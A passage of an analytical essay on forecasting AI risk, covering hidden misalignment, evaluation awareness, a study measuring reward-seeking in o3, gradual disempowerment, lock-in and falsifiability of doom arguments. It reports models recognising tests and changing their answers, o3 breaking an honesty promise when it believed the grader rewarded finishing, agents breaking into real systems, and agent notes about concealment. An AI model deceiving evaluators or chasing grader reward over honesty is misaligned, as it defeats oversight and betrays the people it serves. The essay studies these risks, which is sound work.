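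A graded measure would help. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plots incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and one for how deceptive it was. Forecasters could predict where the worst incident of 2028 will fall on these scales without the two sides having to agree on what counts as "power-seeking". Someone would still have to judge what an agent "knowingly" did.

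### Why good behavior proves so little

Suppose a company runs a thousand safety tests on a new model and it passes them all. We would expect this result if the model is safe, but also if it has hidden goals and can recognize a test.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Say that a safe model always passes, and that a model with hidden goals recognizes either all of the tests, in which case it passes, or none of them, in which case it fails at least one. Let h be the probability of hidden goals before testing and w the chance that a model with such goals recognizes the tests. After a clean record the probability is

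hw / (hw + 1 − h)

With h at 10%, a thousand clean tests reduce the probability only to 9.1% if w is 90%, and to 2.2% if w is 20%. Another thousand tests of the same kind would change neither figure. The company would learn more from making its tests harder to recognize.

Models' ability to recognize tests is a practical problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, show transcripts in which models identify an evaluation as a test and choose their answer accordingly. They also cite Anthropic's finding that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. So researchers can't tell whether a model suspects a test just by reading its written reasoning.

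Bad behavior in a test is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, including the one from January. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. If a model believed the evaluators, it thought it was attacking a practice target. Its behavior was then careless at worst, and is little evidence of what it would do to a target it knew was real.

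Observing ordinary work on a large scale does not fully solve the problem. After its first search missed one of the four cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is decent evidence that open break-ins were rare, but weaker evidence about hidden goals, partly because a model waiting for a better opportunity would have had no reason to break into anything, and partly because the reviewer was itself a Claude model.

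### Low risk, mainly for lack of ability

Companies now publish formal arguments that their models are not secretly dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that the company doesn't know about. The report gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of them. It concludes from two of these that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

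Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. But the report lists as a limitation that models may recognize when they are being evaluated more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken at least two of the four arguments at once, because the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones both depend on observing how models behave.

METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident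 that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A skeptic can say that outside experts looked for a catastrophic risk and judged it low. A worried person can answer that models will not stay too weak to cause a catastrophe as they improve, and that the reviewers put little trust in the other defenses. The worried person's answer seems to me to matter more for forecasting because it implies a prediction. If abilities keep growing and the evidence about alignment doesn't improve, METR should at some point stop agreeing that the risk is low. A question about METR's verdict in 2028 would be easy to resolve.

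It would also have the usual weakness of questions about experts' opinions, and this review shows how much such an opinion can depend on access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR has had wider cooperation elsewhere. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by examining the agents these companies use internally. But even a finding that agents could go rogue inside a company would not settle the crux, which is whether they could survive outside one.

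### Turning a motive into a number

If good behavior fits two explanations, an experimenter can look for a situation in which they predict different behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this for one suspected motive, the pursuit of reward. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell the two apart.

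The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, training manuals and company memos, and trained one copy of a model on a set in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same tasks. If R is how often a copy writes in style f, the measure is

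R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. The main analysis uses log-odds instead of percentages because a style that a model already uses 98% of the time can rise by at most two percentage points.

The documents must describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and the results were useless. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. A direct conflict between two parties rules out that inference. The researchers also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On a set of short programming tasks,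 the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader came out much the same throughout. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set it was the reverse. This is how often the model broke its promise:

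| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the larger gap. But the later version's 87% rate of broken promises was about the same before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. They made it honest once it believed that the grader wanted honesty. It is reassuring that its behavior could change so easily, but worrying that it changed because of what it believed the grader wanted.

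This comes closer to measuring hidden goals than any count of incidents does. But Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, the case that people fear. The results come from coding tasks and from versions of a model that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, and the researchers can't rule out that something else in the documents favored one party.

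### Apes, anecdotes and controls

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming" repeats the mistakes of 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Admirers took this for a new compound word, but she may just have been naming the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teachers had just signed.

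Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in studies of scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and lack a clear theory of what scheming is. They also assume what they are trying to show when they describe models with words such as "wants" and "pretends". In many studies, they report misbehavior in scenarios they wrote that left the model few alternatives.

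This criticism applies to some of the evidence above. *'Be transparent only if asked'* (Garfinkle, 2026) discusses notes that OpenAI's agents left behind and takes its title from the transcripts. The phrase is chilling, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often agents write such things when nothing is wrong. An agent intent on deceiving its developers would also have had good reason not to write it down.

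One good reply is that a single case, however artificial the setting, is enough to refute the claim that a model *can't* do something, and many early studies set out to show no more than that. The other is to run better experiments, and Højmark and colleagues' study has much of what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. It compares matched conditions, tests the method on models whose aims are known, and defines reward-seeking by how behavior changes with the model's beliefs, so a reader need not decide whether o3 "wants" anything. Højmark and colleagues label the transcripts they print as cherry-picked and base their conclusions on the measured rates.

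The incidents of 2026 only partly resolve the complaint about staging. They affected real organizations, but in several cases the agent was in an exercise that called for hacking. The critics are right that such cases need a comparison, for example with the same model on the same task after evaluators tell it plainly that the outside systems are real.

### What a fair test would have to specify

Both sides of the debate over hidden misalignment expect a test for it to come back clean, so they need to agree on what a clean result would mean. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions, about whether aligned AGI will exist by 2070, relies on the opinions of leading safety researchers. Among other conditions, the median researcher must be at least 75% confident that the system is "truly rather than deceptively aligned", and fewer than 10% may be less than 50% confident. Anyone can count the answers,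 but if the system fooled the researchers, the survey would record it as aligned.

A better test would first measure how often the method catches known misalignment. One team would train hidden goals into some copies of a model. A second team, without knowing which, would examine all the copies along with the real model. Suppose the second team catches 80% of the planted goals and wrongly flags 5% of the clean copies. Someone who initially gave the real model a 10% chance of being misaligned should then lower that to about 2% after a clean verdict, or raise it to 64% after a flag. Both sides could agree to those numbers before seeing the results.

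They would also have to name the exact version of the model, because a result for one version may not hold after further training. They should state how often the copies recognized that they were being tested, and require that the examiners see the company's unredacted logs. They also need a rule for flags the company disputes, since another examiner could judge OpenAI's "benign" over-persistence to be sabotage.

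The hardest thing to agree on is whether planted goals resemble those that would arise by accident. A goal that researchers trained into a model over a few days may be much easier to find than one that developed over months of ordinary training. If the method would catch only 30% of accidental goals, a clean result should lower the estimated chance of a hidden goal from 10% to no lower than 7.6%. Skeptics and worried people would probably choose different detection rates, and they should write them down before the test, because afterwards each side will be tempted to choose a rate that suits the result.

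## Worries that lose most of their content: gradual disempowerment, lock-in and lost potential

Hidden misalignment is hard to detect, but people who disagree about it know roughly what a good test would have to find. For other worries, nobody has managed to define what would count as their coming true.

The clearest case is the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2023 adversarial collaboration, for which FRI wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to the philosopher Toby Ord's. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, he includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in some terrible form. After interviews with experts and several drafts, FRI still had no satisfactory criteria for the dystopia, and even less idea how to judge whether humanity's potential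 had been destroyed. It kept only extinction and collapse, which its advisers who were worried about AI thought would cover enough of the danger.

Questions about extinction leave out much of what some people worry about. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* mostly agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. A question about extinction would therefore miss about four fifths of the risk that worried that person.

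Lost potential is the hardest part to judge. One of Bostrom's examples is a future in which progress levels off somewhat above today's level but far below what technology could eventually achieve. Nobody would have to die or even be unhappy in that future. A judge would have to know what humanity could have become in order to call it a catastrophe.

### Could they kill us if they wanted to?

The same commenter suggested replacing the missing criteria with a test of whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The test would apply only to AIs that nobody intended as humanity's successors, or to successors so flawed that the people who appointed them would later regret it. FRI liked this direction because it thought the main thing to define was AI's control of resources and power.

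This test would include a takeover without deaths, which the extinction question misses. But it concerns an ability that the AIs may never use, and AIs that wanted to stay in power would have no reason to demonstrate it. Judges would have to imagine a war between people and machines and decide who would win "easily". The clause about regret would be no easier to judge, because the people who appointed the AIs might be dead by then, or the AIs might have persuaded them that everything had gone well.

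The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and be at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals in 2023. The two groups' median dates were four centuries apart, but it isn't clear that everyone was dating the same event. The commenter wondered whether the question included people who defer to AI advisers that faithfully serve them, people who slowly turn themselves into AIs, or people who carefully choose AI successors. FRI notes that not all participants would consider such a displacement bad.

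### How people could lose influence slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require any AI to seize power. Companies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing. If AI can do the work, the fighting and the administration, institutions have less reason to serve people. Losses of human influence in different institutions can also reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to lobby for weaker labor laws, and voters who get their news from AI systems may not object.

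Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they become unable to secure what they need. Someone who feared absolute disempowerment would want to detect the relative kind early, but in its early stages it looks like prosperity.

Gradual disempowerment can also happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the first companies and politicians to adopt AI succeed, which encourages their competitors to follow. Later, a board that overrules its AI's advice may see the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity, unlike a company, has no central authority or stated objectives, so no particular person or group's loss of control would mark the date when humanity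 lost control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a definition with two conditions: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, and they permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. The second condition is needed because people often delegate decisions but usually keep the power to change the arrangement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, cites a writer who foresees a "slow and irrevocable decline" that ends in a tipping point. But a tipping point is useful to forecasters only if somebody can tell when society has passed it.

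### Five ways to lock people out

The nearest thing to a resolvable version is the question about "administrative disempowerment" from the conditional trees study. It resolves yes if any of these happens in one country by 2030:

| What AI systems do | Threshold | Comparison given in the question | A slower loss that would not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze assets | 1% of people lose access to a non-trivial part of their money for a year, or domestic owners lose access to assets worth 0.5% of GDP | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 | AI sets the terms on which anyone can borrow |
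| Block voting | 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy miss a national election | Felony convictions bar about 2.5% of American adults | Everyone votes, for programs that AI advisers wrote |
| Restrict movement | More than 3% of residents for three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 | AI decides which towns keep their roads and trains |
| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of people for three months, from all of it or from legal parts | None | Everyone is online, reading what AI writes |
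| Restrict housing or jobs | The law bars more than 5% of citizens from certain homes or work for a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry | Employers stop needing most applicants |

Every clause of the question describes an abrupt exclusion that the victims would notice. The process that Kulveit and colleagues fear could run to completion without any such exclusion, and the question would then resolve no.

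It could also resolve yes for something much less serious. The UK's 800,000 frozen accounts equal about 1.2% of its population. The clause covers only people who go without their money for a year, not every frozen account, but a bank regulator's clumsy campaign against fraud could come close to meeting it if AI made the decisions. A police state could meet the clause on movement by using AI to enforce rules that its human rulers wrote. That would be frightening, but it would be an example of people using AI to hold power over others.

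McCaslin and colleagues report that both the superforecasters and the experts nevertheless rated the question the most informative of those resolving by 2030. The superforecasters gave the event a 16% chance on average. If it happened, they would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 13 on average, while the experts would roughly double theirs. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, 16 forecasters gave it 7.9% in January 2025. Manifold's question of the same name stood at 34% in December 2025, but hardly anyone had traded. A commenter there complained that the criteria were far from what most people would understand by the term, which to them suggested an AI taking over a national government through blackmail, wealth or force. So the criteria omit both the slow version of the worry and the most dramatic one.

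### Attempts to measure influence itself

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) find that no widely accepted metrics exist and propose some. Their metrics are based on decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if all their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

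Take a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Minimal coalitions with no humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

The third AI member matters more than the first two, because from then on the AIs can decide everything without a human vote. A count of AI seats would show only a steady rise. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides every question.

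These measures suit formal votes, but a committee of five humans can keep every seat and still lose its influence if an AI chooses the two options the committee votes on. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it practically invisible because people never learn what the AI left out. He suggests tracking trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles.

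Such trends are easy to record but hard to interpret. If doctors override an AI's diagnoses 20% of the time this year and 2% in 2030, the AI may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the same problem with adoption figures in general, since someone who uses AI to write all their code may have gained power. One of its suggestions is to send human reviewers decisions that they ought to reject. A hospital could plant 100 wrong diagnoses among the real ones. Doctors who catch 90 are still supervising the AI, while those who catch only ten are approving its diagnoses without properly checking them. This seems the most promising measure so far, because two people who disagree about AI could accept the result. One commenter pointed out that it would miss reviewers who notice a mistake but say nothing because they fear being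 held liable.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) have already applied a measure to individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In one pattern, people asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged, and some later regretted it.

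Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but a change in who gives feedback could explain it. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that asking people how they feel about disempowerment would be a poor way to measure it.

The low rate is no reassurance about institutions, because a ministry could hand its decisions to AI without any official having an unhealthy conversation. Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

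*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* is more formal. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines the loss to one person as

Disempowerment = V(alone) − E[V(with AI)]

V is how well things go by the person's original goals, and E is an average over what might happen. Someone who could have reached 70 points alone and can expect 55 after years of AI advice has lost 15. The calculation needs those original goals as a fixed standard. If the advice changed the person's goals, they might now rate the same life at 90. The paper leaves that case for later, though it is the main one for many worried people.

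### Labor's share of income

Labor's share of income is much easier to look up. Kulveit and colleagues use it as one indicator of how much the economy still needs people, and note that it stayed near 60% in the United States for about a century. Employee pay and benefits alone have recently made up roughly half of US gross domestic income.

Measures near 60% usually also count part of what self-employed people earn, while the lower figure covers only employees. Anyone who used the first number as the baseline and the second as the result would find a collapse caused mostly by the change in definition.

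Someone who fears gradual disempowerment would expect the employee share to fall eventually, but not necessarily in the next few years, because AI might raise people's pay while it still needs them to direct it. An unworried economist could well expect a fall too, because the share has been falling slowly since about 1970 and profits often do well in an investment boom. Suppose the worried person gives a 60% chance that the share will be below 48% in 2030, and the unworried one gives 45%. If the share is below 48%, the result will favor the worried person by only four to three. Someone who had thought the worried person 20% likely to be right should then move to 25%.

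A much larger fall would be stronger evidence that the economy needs fewer workers, but not evidence that people had lost control of it. If labor's share fell to 20%, people might live well on dividends and public benefits while controlling companies as shareholders and governments as voters. The share could also stay where it is while managers earn high salaries for approving whatever an AI recommends. Income statistics might also leave out what AI systems produce for their own purposes, a gap Caplan and Karnofsky allowed for in their bet.

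Employment has similar problems as a measure of human influence. In June 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* were that overall US employment would be up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035. US employment fell by about 6% in the recession that began in 2007, more than in any of these forecasts, and people did not take that as the end of human influence.

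Kulveit and colleagues propose watching cultural and political measures as well as economic ones. If labor's share of income fell while AI wrote more of the laws and made more of the entertainment, an ordinary economic boom would no longer explain the changes well. But an optimist who expects AI to be safe and enormously useful would predict the same changes. The two sides disagree about whether people could still change course, and none of these figures measures that.

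### Counting authoritarian states

Concentration of power loses less of its content when stated as a prediction, because political scientists already rate governments. In the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit would classify as authoritarian. Two are now, China and Russia. The median expert and the median superforecaster expect about the same number in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance of four or more and 5% of five or more. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada, so a count of four would probably mean two of these had stopped being democracies.

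The question has a public source, a date and a short list of countries, and a yes would include much of what people fear. But a country could lose its fair elections and still not count, because the index has a category, hybrid regimes, between democracy and authoritarian rule. The total could also rise without any government getting worse, if an authoritarian country's economy grew into the top ten.

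A larger gap is that the index rates only states. It could miss a company whose AI systems ran most of the economy while the parliament and elections stayed in place. A summary of a podcast interview by Qureshi describes two gradual routes to the same result: growing inequality, which leaves the public with less power to resist, and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening.

A broader question can include these, but it needs a judge with wide discretion. Manifold's *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power* covers wealth as well as power, and its creator will decide it after looking at pay gaps, media coverage and other factors. Slightly richer billionaires and slightly more surveillance will not count, but a change that is "wow, this is very different and very bad" will. Even if the creator judges this sensibly, the word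 "discontinuously" excludes a slow concentration of power, however far it goes.

### Lock-in and the trouble with forever

Suppose that in 2060 a government has used AI to enforce its values for 25 years. Someone could estimate how much longer it will last with a rule proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. The rule assumes that we are observing the government at a random point in its life, so the chance that something t years old lasts at least another y years is t / (t + y). The chance of another 1,000 years is 25 / 1,025, or 2.4%, and the chance of another million years is 0.0025%.

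People who worry about lock-in would reject the assumption, because AI might remove the causes that ended earlier tyrannies. Rulers died, soldiers refused to shoot, or the next generation wanted something else. These people may be right, but a regime could last for any length of time without proving that it was permanent. FRI's million-year definition of an unrecoverable collapse has the same problem.

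Forecasters can do better by asking what would make disempowerment permanent. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take power back from AI: the AIs would have to agree, people would have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The last two can be tested while people are still in charge. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office could switch off its AI systems for a week each year and see whether the staff can do the work. If 90% of offices passed such a drill in 2028 and 10% passed in 2038, that would be evidence of growing dependence, though the country could still retrain its staff.

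No drill can settle whether the locked-in values are bad. If AI systems permanently enforced a worldwide ban on eating meat, some people would call it tyranny and others the greatest moral advance in history, even if they agreed about every fact. Resolution criteria could specify in advance which values count as bad, but the two sides would want different lists.

### Suffering that nobody can test for

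The worry about digital minds depends on whether a computer program is suffering, and there is no agreed test for that. *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* mentions a "race-to-the-bottom digital minds takeoff" among the ways that progress might backfire, alongside forecasting questions on subjects such as poverty, for which governments do have statistics.

Theories of consciousness conflict on whether a digital computer could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many specialized processes at once, which a program could in principle do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of causes and effects in the hardware, and an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever software it runs. Two judges who held these different theories could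 have complete access to the same system and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

An AI system's own answer about whether it has feelings is weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing full of descriptions of pain, and developers can train them to claim or deny feelings. A survey of philosophers or a law protecting AI systems would show only what philosophers or legislators think.

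Part of the worry can be measured. Companies know how many copies of a model they run and for how long, and whether they let it refuse a task or end a conversation. If a billion copies are running, even a 1% chance that they can suffer might deserve attention. But these measurements only show how large the problem would be if the copies could suffer.

### What better measures could fix

The obstacles differ, and so do the remedies:

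| Obstacle | Where it matters most | What would help | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisive event | Gradual disempowerment | Yearly tests, such as planted errors, with thresholds agreed in advance | How many failed tests add up to a catastrophe |
| Nobody can observe permanence | Lock-in, lost potential | Drills that test whether people can take decisions back | Whether people who fail now would still fail in a century |
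| The verdict depends on values | Lock-in, lost potential, digital suffering | Separate questions about what happens and whether it is bad | Agreement on the second question |
| The judges may be compromised | All of them | Criteria and records fixed now, and several independent panels | Any judge certain to be unaffected |

Better measures would help most with the lack of a decisive event. Economists deal with this problem when they date recessions, which have no single moment of onset. How much better measures can help depends partly on how much judgment people will accept in resolving questions. *AI safety forecasting questions* calls the line between questions fit for a tournament and those that would take too much effort to resolve "fairly arbitrary", and says Manifold would probably accept more of them than Metaculus.

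A harder problem is that the judges themselves may be compromised. A panel that meets in 2060 to decide whether people have lost their influence may have relied on AI advisers for thirty years. Its members would have read histories written by AI, and might sincerely find the question silly. Skeptics can fairly object that worried people could use this argument to dismiss any verdict they dislike. The best protection is to agree now on tests that need little interpretation, such as counting how many of 100 planted errors people catch.

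### Should such a worry count for less?

There are good reasons to give less weight to a worry that nobody can state precisely. If no result could prove its proponents wrong, nothing corrects them when they exaggerate. Vague dangers are also easy to invent, and a government could not afford to act on every one as if its proponents' estimates were right.

A superforecaster commenting on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes a related argument about AI risk in general. People who are persuaded by their own long, informal chain of reasoning should trust it less if careful outsiders remain unconvinced after many hours. Philosophy has many arguments with plausible premises that never convince most philosophers. The case for gradual disempowerment is also long and informal, with steps involving the economy, culture and the state.

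Other commenters replied that the organizers had picked these outsiders for their skepticism, and that their good records came from geopolitical questions that resolved within months. The superforecaster answered that the less selected group in the 2022 tournament hadn't changed its forecasts either. That is some evidence against the argument, but it concerns extinction by 2100, and nobody has run a similar exercise on gradual disempowerment.

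The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that some real losses of power would have failed every test of this kind. Suppose a Roman in 40 BC had asked whether the Republic would end within twenty years. Augustus kept the Senate and the consuls, and in 27 BC he announced that he had restored the Republic, so any official judge would have resolved the question as no. Hardly any historians doubt that the Republic ended, though they still disagree about when.

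It is therefore fair to apply the discount to precise numbers. Someone who gives lock-in a 35% chance but can't say what would count as lock-in has no basis for choosing 35% over 15%. A skeptic who gives it one chance in a thousand has the same problem, because without criteria the low number is as hard to check as the high one.

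## Whether a theory that predicts only the final outcome can be tested

Yudkowsky predicts that everyone will die if anyone uses today's methods to build an AI far more capable than people. That outcome is easier to define than lock-in, and the prediction is falsifiable. But people have to decide whether to believe it before anyone builds such an AI, and critics complain that his theory implies almost nothing about what will happen until then.

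### The charge

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods produce AIs with goals nobody chose, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. The three critics want evidence from existing systems, not a hostile superintelligence, and they consider the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about those systems. They have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they mention that people accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

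Barnett had already made much the same complaint in 2024 about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He understood that several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that anyone so confident in their model of AI should be able to use it to predict something unusual about the years before the catastrophe. If that prediction came true, other people would have a reason to believe the rest of the model.

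In the discussion under *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a commenter called 1a3orn argues by analogy that someone who knows an asteroid will hit the Earth should also know where it will appear in the sky beforehand. Society would want to check that prediction before moving into underground bunkers.

Barnett and colleagues also think the evidence already counts against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, though the critics think the theory "would most naturally predict" that they would. But if the theory does predict this, it is testable and has failed a test. The complaints that the theory is untestable and that the evidence counts against it are consistent only as a criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares argue. According to the essay, the two did not foresee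 today's language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both.

In a point-by-point reply to the essay, S.K. denies that the theory predicts any plotting yet. No known model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing. On this reading, the absence of plotting doesn't count against the theory, but the two sides also expect much the same behavior for now.

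### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. *Book Review* quotes their view that some aspects of the future are predictable, others are "impossibly hard calls", and competent forecasters know the difference. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* also quotes their examples of easy calls, which include a lottery ticket losing and an ice cube melting. Other defenders have added chess engines, chemical reactions, radioactive atoms and the climate. Critics answer that good theories of this kind can also be checked before the final outcome.

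| Case | Easy to predict | Hard to predict | What anyone can check earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | It will lose | The winning numbers | How often other tickets lost |
| Ice cube in hot water | It will melt | Where each molecule will go | The cube shrinks and the water cools |
| Person against a chess engine | The engine will win | Its moves | Its earlier games |
| Chemical reaction | The final mixture | Unstable intermediate stages | The same reaction in another flask |
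| Atom with a half-life of one minute | It will have decayed within an hour | The moment it decays | Half of a large sample decays in a minute |
| Climate | The range of temperatures in 2100, for given emissions | The weather in two months | Average temperatures in 2040 and 2070 |
| Asteroid | It will hit the Earth | Its color | Its position in the sky |

The examples do show that people can predict an outcome without knowing the path to it. If someone drops 20 grams of melting ice into 250 grams of water at 80°C, the water will end up at about 68°C, ignoring heat lost to the glass and the air. Physicists can calculate this without tracking any molecules, but they trust the calculation because it has worked in many other cases. All the easy calls in the table rest on theories that people have tested on other cases, and most of those theories also predict something about what happens along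 the way.

MIRI's classic example is that anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99%. But chess programs' ratings come from thousands of games, and humanity has never faced a superintelligence. Barnett also objects that the comparison assumes most of what is in dispute, namely that all the humans are on one side and all the AIs on the other, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the AI wants to win. It also leaves open whether winning means killing everyone or just ending up with more resources.

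The chemical example has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't include how long the change will take. Chemists can calculate that graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but diamonds don't turn into graphite on any timescale that matters to people. A theory of where AI is heading could likewise be right about the outcome and still be useless to a government planning for this century.

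Some final outcomes are easy to predict because they can't be undone. Nobody knows whether a particular 40-year-old will be alive in 40 years, but they will almost certainly be dead in 100. Extinction can't be undone either, so its total probability can only grow as the period gets longer. How much it grows depends on how the annual risk changes. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a total of 63% over a century, but a risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years gives only about 18%. A pessimist therefore needs a reason to think that people won't get better at reducing the risk.

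Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the final outcome because they think the decisive danger appears only once an AI could overpower humanity. Until then, it is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. Afterwards, all the safety measures must already work, because nobody will get a second try. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in a similar position while people notice problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares have compared this to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, whether they grow up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody can learn anything from them.

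The theory that AIs with bad goals will eventually cause a catastrophe can be tested before then if some of them would try too early and fail. If these AIs sometimes overestimate their own strength, a few will attack too soon, so the theory predicts failed attempts. It predicts nothing before the catastrophe only if every one of them waits for the right moment, which is a much stronger claim than that their goals are bad.

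### How much an observation is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation E should change the probability of a theory T:

P(T|E) = P(T) × P(E|T) / [P(T) × P(E|T) + P(¬T) × P(E|¬T)]

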